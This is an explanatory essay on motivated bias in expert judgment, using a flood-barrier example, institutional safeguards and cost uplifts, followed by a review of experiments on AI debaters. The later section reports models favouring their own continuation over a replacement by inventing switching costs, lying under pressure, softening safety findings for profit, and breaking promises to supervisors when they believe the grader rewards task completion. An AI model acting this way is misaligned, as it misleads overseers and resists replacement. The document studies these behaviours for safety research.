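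We can learn little from these results about an engineer with a contract at stake, whose main error is that the whole range is too high. Widening the range could even make the decision worse. If the analyst had widened the engineer's curve by 30 percent with the median still at 4.70 metres, the probability of passing 5 metres would have risen from 0.37 to 0.40, enough for the city to build.

Counterfactuals have been tested more directly. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case greatly reduced the bias in a mock trial, but a similar exercise failed with practising attorneys. In a milder version, the analyst asks for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities before the best estimate, hoping to make people consider other possibilities. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend this for one-off events but call the benefit a sensible intuition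 that researchers have not tested enough.

The encoding stage could also strengthen a bias. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Some had to give a probability for every possible outcome, as in an SRI interview. This usually increased their overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed, although the researchers had expected it to have the opposite effect. An engineer who has spent half an hour drawing a curve around a biased median may therefore be harder to persuade afterwards. This supports SRI's practice of asking for counterfactuals before drawing the curve.

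The case for rewording, decomposition and accountability rests mostly on analysts' experience and on reasoning like that above. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list all three as remedies for motivational bias without citing a trial on experts who had a stake. The experiments since 2020 have mainly concerned overconfidence. No published experiment seems to have given experts a stake, put a random half of them through an interview like SRI's, and compared the two groups' probabilities.

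Ed's interview cannot fill that gap, although his answers changed a lot. At first he thought a bet on sales above 1,000 was as good as a bet on a wheel with 45 percent orange. By the end, the wheel needed 65 percent orange to match the sales bet. The interviewer seems to have recorded the first answer the wrong way round, as a 45 percent chance of sales below 1,000, and so would have seen a change of 10 points instead of 20. Ed may have stopped giving the low estimates he was used to beating, or he may have started to promote a machine he wanted the company to approve. Staël von Holstein and Matheson themselves consider it impossible to measure an expert's honesty separately from other sources of bias.

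### When the analyst pushes too hard

The flood engineer's answer fell from 0.45 to 0.32, which changed the city's decision. But an analyst who expects exaggeration may keep asking questions until the number falls, and an honest expert may lower an accurate estimate under that pressure. If the true probability was 0.45, the interview led the city to reject a barrier it needed, at an average cost of $5 million.

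Hanea and colleagues advise that the analyst and the person running the discussion should have no stake in the decision. An analyst working for opponents of the barrier could follow every step of the SRI interview and still get a low estimate by questioning only the answers that favour building. The city can make this harder by approving the list of questions before the engineer gives a first estimate and requiring the analyst to ask all of them, whatever that estimate is.

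## Choosing experts, assigning roles and correcting from outside

An interviewer tries to get a better estimate from an expert who has a stake. The city has two alternatives that don't require finding out what the flood engineer really believes. It can get the estimate from somebody else and use the engineer only as a source of information, or it can adjust the engineer's estimate using the record of past cases.

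### Excluding experts and disclosing interests

The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, excludes many experts with a stake in its findings. Under rules adopted in March 2025, nobody who works for the food industry, or who controls investments in a company that EFSA's findings affect, may sit on a scientific panel on any subject (EFSA, 2025). Consulting for a company excludes an expert only from panels on the same subject, until two years after the work ends. Panel members may get no more than 25 percent of their research funding on the panel's subject from private sources. The two-year wait covers both sides of a dispute, since EFSA applies it to staff of campaigning groups as well as companies.

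Scientists at universities and public agencies can usually serve as experts, unless their job includes deciding how to manage the risk they would assess. Like the decision analyst's division of labour, this exception stops the people who make a decision from also judging the facts behind it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), which is not official policy, applies a similar standard to experts who supply probabilities. The task force wanted them to have no financial conflict of interest or other tie that would make them look partial.

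The flood engineer would fail both tests, and the city would lose whatever the engineer knows about the river. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) says that the best group of experts will often include industry staff with practical experience. Its imaginary panel has a scheduler from a food haulage company and an inspector from a maker of ready meals. The guidance also describes an elicitation about dam failures in which engineers did better than academics on test questions with known answers.

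Excluding the most eminent people may reduce accuracy less than their reputations suggest. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which specialists, from epidemiologists to frog biologists, rated each other's ability and then answered factual questions in their own fields. Those rated highest were no more accurate than the rest. But the engineer's advantage is years of work on this particular river rather than a reputation, so the finding may not apply to excluding the engineer.

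Suppose the engineer's stake adds 0.05 to every estimate, and the engineer's other errors have a standard deviation of 0.08. An outside hydrologist has no bias but knows the river less well, and makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The engineer's typical error is then

√(0.05² + 0.08²) = 0.09,

which is smaller than the hydrologist's 0.15. Replacing the engineer with this one hydrologist improves the estimate only if the engineer's bias is larger than about 0.13.

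The city could also replace the engineer with several hydrologists. If their errors are independent, the average of five has a typical error of 0.15/√5, or 0.07, and the city does better without the engineer. But experts who trained on the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. EPA cites work by Clemen and Winkler showing that extra experts add little when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, five hydrologists are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, the typical error of their average is 0.12, and the engineer is again the better source.

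The city can keep the engineer and disclose the engineer's interest in the decision, but readers must then guess how much to discount the estimate. According to UCSF PRHE (2025), a health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, a National Academies report found that disclosure does not remove a review panel's bias and sometimes makes it worse. One possible reason is that people who have admitted an interest feel freer to argue for it.

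One compromise is to let interested experts contribute without letting them decide anything. The International Agency for Research on Cancer invites a few specialists with conflicts of interest to join its discussions when their knowledge is critical. EFSA has stricter rules for what it calls hearing experts, who must publish their interests. They may present information and answer questions, but they may not draft the opinion, join the panel's discussion of it or vote. Under such rules, the engineer could still tell the city that long wet spells fill the reservoir before the largest storms, while someone else used that fact to estimate a probability.

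### When opposite biases cancel

The city might instead invite experts from both sides. Suppose two experts would each put the chance of a flood at 0.35 if they had no stake. One works for the firm that wants to build the barrier, and the other works for landowners who would lose fields to it. The city averages their answers and builds if the result is at least 0.4.

| | Firm's engineer | Landowners' hydrologist | Average |
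|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and opposite biases | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The firm has more to gain | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Both want the barrier | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.45 |

The biases cancel only when they are equal. In the other two cases, the city builds a barrier that costs it $5 million more on average than having no barrier. The number of experts on each side also matters. Three engineers at 0.45 and one hydrologist at 0.25 average 0.40, which is just enough for the city to build, even though no single bias is larger than in the first row.

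In experiments that included a neutral group, comparing its answer with the average of the two sides gives some idea of how well their biases cancel. In the debating tournaments, the two sides' average was close to the adjudicators' answer, so the biases almost cancelled. In Otzipka and Volbert's German experiment, the midpoint of the two sides was 4.5 points below the average for experts working for the court, though that difference could be due to chance.

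The third row is the most dangerous because the answers don't reveal the problem. EFSA points out that an average can be more accurate than the best single expert when the answers fall on both sides of the truth, but not when they all fall on the same side. Two experts who agree on 0.45 also look more trustworthy than two who say 0.25 and 0.45. When all the local hydrologists share an interest, the city has to look for experts in another region, or in a field that gains nothing from flood defences.

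The usual way of finding experts can make this worse. Analysts often ask each expert to suggest others, and people tend to suggest colleagues who share their opinions and interests. EFSA therefore recommends also asking for "counter-experts", who are known to disagree with the experts already on the list.

Whoever chooses the panel can also influence the result, even when the panel looks balanced. E&E News reports a dispute over a pool of experts that the EPA assembled during the first Trump administration's reviews of national soot and ozone limits. The agency called the pool "very balanced" because it included half a dozen academics alongside people from industry and consulting. Chris Frey, a former chairman of the agency's clean air committee, objected that officials who pick the people they want will get the answers they want. Academics can share industry's position, so a mix of employers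 does not guarantee a mix of views. The EPA's task force left open whether the agency paying for an elicitation should choose the experts or a third party should.

Averaging also gives a dishonest expert a reason to exaggerate more. Suppose five experts report 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.35. If the last expert says 0.80 instead, the mean rises to 0.42 and the city builds. The median stays at 0.35, so using it protects the city from one extreme answer. It doesn't protect the city from three experts with the same interest, because one of them will always give the middle answer.

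### Separating proponents from evaluators

American nuclear regulators have a procedure that lets experts argue for their own views but gives the final judgment to other people. It arose because two large studies in the 1980s, both reliant on expert judgment, reached very different results about earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidance in 1997. The current version is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018.

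A proponent is an expert who argues for a particular model, often their own. The evaluators are a separate team who must consider all the models and data, including those that no proponent defends. In the more elaborate studies, they work through three workshops:

1. The evaluators and outside specialists identify the important questions and the available data.
2. Proponents of rival models debate them, and the evaluators challenge each proponent to defend their interpretation.
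3. The evaluators present their own preliminary model, and a panel of independent reviewers challenges it.

The evaluators then decide how much weight each model deserves, and the weights determine the final probabilities. Suppose the city adopted this procedure. The firm's engineer defends a model with wetter winters, which gives a 0.45 chance of a flood, and the landowners' hydrologist defends one based on the last twenty dry years, which gives 0.25. Two evaluators with no stake give these models weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the probability is

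0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.33.

A simple average would have been 0.35. Here the weights depend on the reasons for each model, so a proponent gains nothing by inflating a number without better evidence for it. The evaluators can also build a third model or reject one. NRC tells them to leave out any model they find indefensible rather than include it with a small weight to look thorough.

Several rules are meant to keep evaluators to their role. Evaluators must write down the technical reasons for every weight and every exclusion. The reviewers follow the work from the start, and the study is not complete until they send the sponsor a letter closing their review. Once the study has begun, the sponsor, which may be the company that owns the plant, is allowed to intervene only on the schedule and deliverables.

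Another rule keeps the evaluators from seeing which answer would be convenient. A company may already have chosen a reactor design that regulators have certified for a certain strength of shaking, and evaluators who know this may be tempted to keep their estimate below it. Under the guidelines, evaluators should therefore not know the numerical results partway through such a project. Early results can still help them see which questions matter most, so the analyst shows the results on a relative scale, with every level of shaking divided by that of a reference case. The city could similarly avoid telling its evaluators that it will build at 0.4.

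NRC recommends documenting evaluators' conflicts of interest but does not treat them as an automatic reason for exclusion. The sponsor also pays for the study, appoints its manager and may help to find the chair of the review panel. Separating the roles therefore does not remove an incentive to please the sponsor, although it does remove the incentive to win an argument.

Little direct evidence shows whether the procedure makes probabilities more accurate. NRC accepts that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the full range of defensible views, so confidence in a study has to come from how faithfully the participants followed the procedure. Comparing the probabilities with outcomes doesn't help either, because the studies estimate the probability of shaking so rare that a plant may close without ever experiencing it. NRC predicts, but has not measured, that the more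 elaborate studies will do better because more people examine the work.

The experiments on advocates indirectly support giving experts a neutral role. In Spamann's mock hearings, the students acting as justices made predictions that fell between those of the two sides' lawyers, so a neutral role does seem to keep people from moving toward one side. But those students had no earlier position. A seismologist who has defended one model for twenty years may find it much harder to be neutral about it during a study, and no experiment seems to have tested that.

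### Correcting with the record of past projects

The city can also correct an estimate without finding better people to make it. Reference class forecasting starts from the results of similar past projects rather than the details of the new one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the underlying idea in the 1970s, and Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for infrastructure. The analyst collects comparable finished projects, calculates how far each exceeded its estimated cost, and raises the new estimate by enough to have covered the overrun in a chosen share of them.

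Since 2003, the British Treasury has required appraisals of public projects to include an explicit adjustment of this kind, called an optimism uplift. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI drew up figures for the Department for Transport. For railways, they recommended adding 40 percent to the estimated cost if the department would accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57 percent if it would accept only a 20 percent chance. The department has since revised its figures, but the method is the same.

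Suppose a promoter estimates that a new rail line will cost £200 million. The two uplifts give

£200 million × 1.40 = £280 million
£200 million × 1.57 = £314 million.

If the line's benefits are worth £300 million, they exceed its cost with the smaller uplift but not with the larger one. The smaller uplift is better for deciding whether to build, because it is close to the 39 percent average overrun in Flyvbjerg's more recent data on rail. The larger one includes a margin of safety, which makes sense for a budget the city cannot afford to exceed. Using it to decide whether to build would hide a value judgment in a forecast, as the cautious engineer did by raising a probability.

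It is hard to tell whether uplifts have improved British forecasts. They have not ended overruns. London's Crossrail line, which Parliament approved in 2008, cost about £4 billion more than its 2010 budget of £14.8 billion. Even a large fall in average overruns would prove little, because adding an uplift to the estimate automatically reduces the measured overrun. If the £200 million line ends up costing £280 million, the overrun is 40 percent of the original estimate but zero percent of the uplifted one, although the promoter was just as wrong and the line cost just as much. A better test would be to compare final costs with the promoters' estimates before any uplift, and to check whether governments had rejected more bad projects. No government seems to have tested uplifts by applying them to a random half of its projects.

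Forecasters can also adapt. A promoter who wants the official figure to be £200 million and knows that the department will add 40 percent can submit £143 million. If the line then costs £280 million, its recorded overrun will be 96 percent. Once enough promoters do this, the department will have to raise the uplift to 96 percent, and the next promoter will submit £102 million. The engineer in the cheap-talk model likewise exaggerated more as the city discounted more.

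An equal 40% uplift hurts honest promoters most. One who correctly estimates £280 million will see the department raise it to £392 million, and may decide there is no advantage in estimating honestly. The uplift also leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so if two lines compete for the same money, the one whose promoter understated its costs by more still looks cheaper.

The department could avoid the problem by ignoring the promoter's estimate and using the cost of similar lines instead. If those have cost £14 million per kilometre, a 20-kilometre line should cost about £280 million. But this also discards what the promoter knows about the site, such as whether the line needs a tunnel. The department can let promoters argue for an adjustment, but should ask them for evidence that an independent engineer can check.

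The same approach works for probabilities. Suppose the city finds 60 rivers with similar rainfall and fifty years of records, and 20 of them rose above a mark equivalent to 5 metres at the town bridge. That gives a probability of 0.33, and the engineer who says 0.45 must explain why this river is more dangerous than the others. With only 60 rivers, the standard error is 0.06, so a probability of 0.4 is still consistent with the record. The engineer may also object that only the 20 rivers with a reservoir upstream are comparable, and that 9 of those flooded, which gives exactly 0.45. The objection may be sound, or the engineer may have chosen those rivers because they support the estimate. The city can guard against such a choice by having someone with no stake select the rivers before anybody counts the floods.

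## What the human evidence predicts about AI debaters, and what tests show

In an AI debate over the flood barrier, the model arguing for building it and the model arguing against would both have a stake in the probability of a flood, much like the firm's engineer and the landowners' hydrologist. If models respond to that stake as people do, the human evidence supports four predictions:

1. A model told to win will state factual probabilities that favour its side, as human debaters did after 15 minutes of preparation.
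2. Hearing the opponent will not close the gap between the two sides, because an hour of debate left most of the human gap in place.
3. Ambiguous facts will move most. Forensic experts' scores depended more on who had hired them when the scale called for judgment.
4. Debaters will argue better for what they already believe. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to people whose beliefs happened to suit their side.

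Experiments on language models bear on all four, but none seems to have measured the side gap in factual probabilities.

### Where the analogy is weak

A human advocate may want money, more work or the respect of a team. A model's stake comes from its prompt or its training. A prompt can include an instruction to convince the judge, which applies only during that conversation. In training, developers run many debates and adjust the model to produce more of whatever won. The resulting habits carry over to later conversations, even when nobody mentions winning. Most of the experiments below put the stake in the prompt, so they may be a poor guide to a model that has trained on thousands of debates. Such a model also faces no penalty for an inaccurate probability unless its developers add one, much like a human adviser who loses nothing by giving a wrong estimate.

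Researchers disagree about whether a model has a stable credence. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, as long as its answers to related questions agree. Many answers would fail that test. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, in more than one wording, and discarded 155 because at least one model was inconsistent. People's probabilities also depend partly on how an analyst asks for them, so models and people may differ only in degree.

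Total bias is easier to measure in models than in people. Nobody can observe what an engineer would have believed without the contract, but a researcher can give the same river records to a fresh copy of a model, without assigning it a side, and ask for a probability. The total bias is the difference between that probability and the debater's. Separating misreporting from sincere distortion is harder in models than in people, because it requires knowing what the debater itself believes.

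### Do models favour the side they are given?

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a business objective changes how a model judges a safety problem. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products manufacturer. Each document they read described a possible problem and included reassurance from a company expert. In one, seven of the factory's twelve near misses had happened on the third shift, and the safety manager attributed this to the shift's good reporting habits.

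One prompt gave no objective. A second told the model to maximise the company's profitability and said it would be judged on avoiding both false alarms and missed risks. A third also listed the costs of each kind of mistake. The experiment covered every combination of the three prompts, three documents and eight models, with 50 trials of each, or 3,600 in total.

With no objective, the models recommended informing the board in 74.4 percent of trials. This fell to 60.5 percent with the profit objective and 66.0 percent with the version that listed costs. With either profit prompt, the models also rated the problems in the same documents as less severe. They chose "low" severity more often than they did without an objective, when it made up 0.3 percent of ratings.

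These results come from many trials but only three documents, so they are less general than they look. However, So found a shift in the same direction in five other industries, where the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance rose by an average of 12 points, compared with 6.8 points in the main experiment.

In a further test on four models, a simple profit objective raised that share by 8.3 points, while a safety objective changed it by only 0.6 points. One argument from this result is that the models were not just following instructions, since a safety objective would then have made them more cautious. But the standard error is about 3 points, so the safety objective could have lowered the share by as much as 6 points. The models may also have already treated safety as important when the prompt gave no objective.

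The effect of the profit objective differed greatly between models. It raised the share of reassured answers by 20.7 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed the share for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3. A developer would therefore have to test the model it planned to use as a debater.

Other experiments gave models a role instead of a business objective. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on whether an organisation should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. Thirteen models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 61.3 percent for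 GPT-5.2-Chat and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models' reasons included factual claims. Biased models invented costs of switching when they were the system in use, and dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were the replacement. A debater with a stake in the decision would bias its probability of a flood in a similar way. The design controls for prior beliefs better than random assignment does, because the same model takes both sides of the same question. However, Migliarini and colleagues measured recommendations rather than probabilities, and the models might have just been acting out their roles.

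Two other papers report similar results. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) reports that models wrote more biased summaries of Swiss court cases when given the role of the plaintiff's attorney than when given no role. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a small Qwen model changed its answer 77 percent of the time under pressure from an incentive but never in response to comparable changes in style, so it was probably not just reacting to any change in wording.

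*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of human-like bias. The researchers gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion, without assigning the models a personality or a party. In one of the original studies, people who expected to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's across the experimental conditions, and a few correlations were slightly negative. Only three of the ten answered often enough for the researchers to analyse their responses in all four studies.

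This is weak evidence about debaters, because a debater's prompt gives it a position to defend, while a model with no party has nothing to defend when asked to justify its party affiliation. Pate and colleagues also measured support for policies, which depends on values as well as facts. Still, their results suggest that a cue that biases people may not bias a model, and that a model may need an explicit role or objective before it shows any bias.

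### Changed beliefs or changed reports?

The severity ratings are better evidence of factual bias than the fall in recommendations to inform the board, although So prefers the recommendations measure because it needs no definition of severity. Whether to inform a board depends partly on how bad a false alarm would be, and an objective can properly change that. The models could therefore have recommended it less often without misjudging the facts.

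According to So, the lower ratings show a change in how the models perceived the risk, because a model that merely chose not to act would have rated the risk the same. But the ratings were in the same report to the finance chief and the board as the recommendations, and a model could have lowered both to justify keeping quiet. The form also did not say whether "severity" meant harm to people or to the business, as So acknowledges.

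The models' written reasoning does not settle whether they had sincerely talked themselves out of worrying about the risk or were inventing an excuse, because they might write the same thing in either case. More than 99 percent of the reasoning traces acknowledged the risk, and the profit objective raised the share that used financial arguments to dismiss it from 24.2 to 36.1 percent. So's study did not ask the models for a separate, private rating, which would have been better evidence.

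The MASK benchmark separates statements from beliefs more clearly. Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 tasks that gave a model a reason to state something false, such as drafting a misleading press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact several times in a neutral way, and counted a lie when its statement under pressure contradicted its consistent neutral answer.

Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the tasks, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but no more honest. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be very different. When questioned afterwards, models reported having lied, which suggests that the pressure changed what they said more than what they believed.

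An instruction to win a debate creates a similar pressure. But the benchmark detects only statements that contradict a belief outright, so it would miss a debater that believed the chance of a flood was 0.30 and told the judge 0.45.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence of something like self-persuasion. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and was then told to ignore the essay and rate him from its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved toward the position it had just argued, and the ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 3.8 standard deviations.

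Comparing that figure with effect sizes from experiments on people, where it would be enormous, is misleading. The standard deviation in those experiments includes differences between people, while here it includes only differences between repeated answers from one model, which are usually much smaller. A modest change on the seven-point scale could therefore produce a very large effect size.

Lehr and colleagues suggest that part of the effect comes from how models generate text. The essay stays in the conversation, and a model that has just written a page of praise is more likely to keep praising. The gap was larger when GPT-4o was told it was free to choose its essay (4.2 standard deviations) than when it was ordered to write a particular one (3.2), and they do not think this explanation predicts that difference. In a debate, a model's own speeches also stay in its context until the end,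 so they could bias its private answers even if it had no interest in winning.

### A stake that grows in training

A prompt may have less influence than what a model learned about rewards in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that its grader, the process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task above all, while the other's implied that the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

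| Percentage that broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late version of o3 | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The model's beliefs about its grader mattered far more after further training. The judge grades a debater during training, so the debater might learn to state whatever probability judges find persuasive, even when the prompt asks for an honest one. But the late version broke its promise least often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so the effect of training on a debater's probabilities should depend on what the judge rewards.

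The experiment involved promises about code, and the trend was clear on only some of the researchers' tasks. No one has tested whether training to win debates widens the side gap.

### Does hearing the opponent help?

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it placed a bet from 0 to 100 to show how likely it thought it was to win. There were four conditions, with 60 debates in each:

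| | Average bet after opening | Average bet after closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model, told they were equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that each had exactly a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two equally capable copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

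Only one side can win, so the bets of well-calibrated debaters should average 50 in every round. Bets were private in the first three conditions, and confidence rose in all four as the debaters received more of their opponents' arguments. Even the copies that were told their chances were equal raised their average bet from 50.0 to 57.1.

The bets may exaggerate the models' confidence. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of the bets as amounts of money. At even odds, a gambler who cares only about the average gain should bet all $100 even if they believe their chance of winning is only 55 percent. A model that reasoned this way would bet far more than its credence. This could explain the high bets, but not why debaters became more optimistic during the debate.

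The models had a reason to bluff when bets were public, since a confident bet might intimidate the opponent, but their average opening bet was about the same as when bets were private. When a model's private explanation included a number, that number did not match the bet 20.4 percent of the time in the public condition, compared with 17.6 percent in the corresponding private condition. Fewer than half of the explanations included a number, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Bluffing therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the high bets.

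None of these results measure factual beliefs. A debater arguing for the barrier could think a flood is unlikely and still expect to win because its opponent argues badly. At the human tournaments, confidence and factual beliefs did not move together, so we can't infer from the rise in the models' bets whether or how their factual beliefs changed.

Asking each debater to consider why its opponent might win reduced the rise in confidence from about 11 points to 3. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case similarly reduced the bias in the mock trial.

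Research on whether debate changes models' positions is mixed. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models exchanged arguments before answering a question. The probability a model gave its existing answer stayed close to 1 and barely changed, even after another model objected. The small change may understate the objection's effect, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 makes the alternatives ten times as likely.

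Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found much larger changes. They asked pairs of models to take sides on moral dilemmas and on whether to comply with unsafe requests, and try to convince each other. After the debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 percent. On a 100-point scale of agreement, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points.

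Some of this movement could be noise, because a model that answers at random will also change some of its answers. But noise is unlikely to explain most of it, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers on a different set of political questions after doing its own research. Geng and colleagues' result seriously challenges the prediction that an opponent will make little difference. However, their questions were mostly about values, and the models did not have to persuade a judge. A debater with a fixed side may use its opponent's arguments only to find something to attack.

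### Do ambiguous facts move most?

The researcher So deliberately chose documents that a competent reviewer could read either way. When a document described an obvious danger, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, every model flagged it regardless of its objective. Migliarini and colleagues likewise found the most bias when the replacement system was less than 2 percentage points better than the existing one.

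These results fit the prediction, but yes-or-no recommendations would show the same pattern even if ambiguity made no difference. Suppose that arguing for the barrier raises every estimate of the probability of a flood by 0.05, and that the model recommends building it when the estimate is at least 0.4. The bias changes the recommendation only if the neutral estimate was between 0.35 and 0.4, so it would go unnoticed at 0.1 or 0.8. Researchers would have to ask for probabilities to find out whether bias shifts estimates more when the facts are ambiguous.

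The MASK results also suggest that AI debaters may misstate even clear facts, since many models misstated ones that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate. Ambiguity helps people deceive themselves, but a liar needs no supporting evidence and only has to avoid getting caught. An opponent can easily expose a false claim about the poverty rate, but would find it much harder to prove that a probability estimate of 0.45 is dishonest.

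More reasoning seems to reduce the bias in at least some models. Migliarini and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 69.8 percent of scenarios at its lowest reasoning setting and in 37.9 percent at its highest. In a small follow-up by So, high reasoning effort reduced the effect of the profit objective on o4-mini from about 20 points to 3. In both experiments, the model had the relevant information, as did the people who could count coloured dots. Extra reasoning may help less when the evidence is incomplete. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models were less overconfident about winning.

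### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Carro and colleagues tested this on the 145 questions that passed their consistency check. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. When debaters could choose a side, they often abandoned their own opinion if the researchers described a judge who disagreed with it, but rarely did so if the researchers gave no description of the judge. A debater's choice of side is therefore poor evidence of its opinion.

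When both models argued each side in turn, o3 won 80 percent of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69 percent against GPT-4o and 61 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 won 63 percent against Gemini and 56 percent against GPT-4o. These win rates reflect general skill. Carro and colleagues also compared each model's debates for and against its own opinion, and all four were more persuasive when arguing for it.

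The judge's opinions could explain this result. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, reached the same verdict on a question 84.5 percent of the time, regardless of who was debating. It probably shared the debaters' opinions on many of the questions, such as whether to mock a shopper who cannot reach the top shelf. A debater arguing for its own opinion would then also be arguing for the judge's, and could win more often without arguing any better.

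A separate comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's opinion and one against it, without being told which was which. It usually rated the argument against the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may require more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people.

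*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) offers somewhat better support for the prediction. In spoken conversations, models tried to persuade people either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. Without instructions to persuade, the models leaned toward "not far enough", and they argued that side more effectively. They gave coherent arguments with evidence for it even when the listener disagreed. When assigned "too far", they hedged and changed the subject.

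Listeners also resisted "too far" more, which may have contributed to the hedging, and the result comes from only one topic. Nobody has yet tested whether a debater argues better when it believes the facts favour its side. If it does, assigning sides at random will not make a debate fair, because one model will still be arguing against what it believes.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have assigned language models to opposite sides of a dispute and asked them for the probabilities of facts that matter to it. Researchers could do this with about 400 disputes over practical decisions, such as whether a town should build a flood barrier. Each dispute would come with a file of evidence and one factual statement that helps one side if true. The researchers should be able to check whether the statement is true, but the answer should not be in the models' training data.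 For example, the statement could be about a river level measured after training ended.

Detective stories are another possible source. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one model accuses a story's real culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. The paper is about how arguments sway the judge, but the same stories could be used to test the debaters. Researchers could ask both models how likely a suspect is to have had a key to the house, and compare their answers with the solution. However, guilt is a factual question, so the stories could not replace disputes about what to do.

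For each dispute, the experiment would follow these steps:

1. A copy of the model reads the file without a side and states a probability.
2. Two more copies read the same file. The prompt tells one to argue for the action and the other to argue against it, and tells both to win.
3. After they prepare their cases, the researchers duplicate each conversation and question only the duplicates. The original debaters never see the question, so it cannot affect the debate.
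4. Half of the duplicates learn that the judge will see their number. The others learn that only the researchers will see it and that they will score it for accuracy.
5. A fresh copy with no side reads the file and one debater's notes, and states a probability.
6. The original debaters hold their debate, and the researchers question new duplicates afterwards.

Suppose the copy with no side puts the chance of a flood at 0.33, and the other answers before the debate are:

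| | For the barrier | Against the barrier | Side gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number for the judge | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Private number, scored for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Fresh copy that read the debater's notes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The public gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when the judge cannot see the debaters' probabilities, which suggests that the debaters were misreporting. Reading one-sided notes is enough to produce 0.07 of the remaining gap, and the last 0.03 seems to depend on having a side to defend. Human experiments cannot easily separate these two effects, because researchers cannot give an advocate's notes to an otherwise identical person who has no side to defend.

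A debater may still give a dishonest number in private. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a stated reward as a test and answer accordingly. A model might likewise doubt that its answer was private, or give the answer it thinks the researchers want. Matching private and public answers would not alone prove that the debaters were sincere.

The way researchers ask for the probabilities also matters. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models asked directly for a probability tend to answer near 0 or 1. A debater that would say 0.98 with no side to argue has almost no room to go higher. Researchers could instead ask the model to divide 100 points among several ranges of the river's highest level, and calculate the probability from the points it gives each range.

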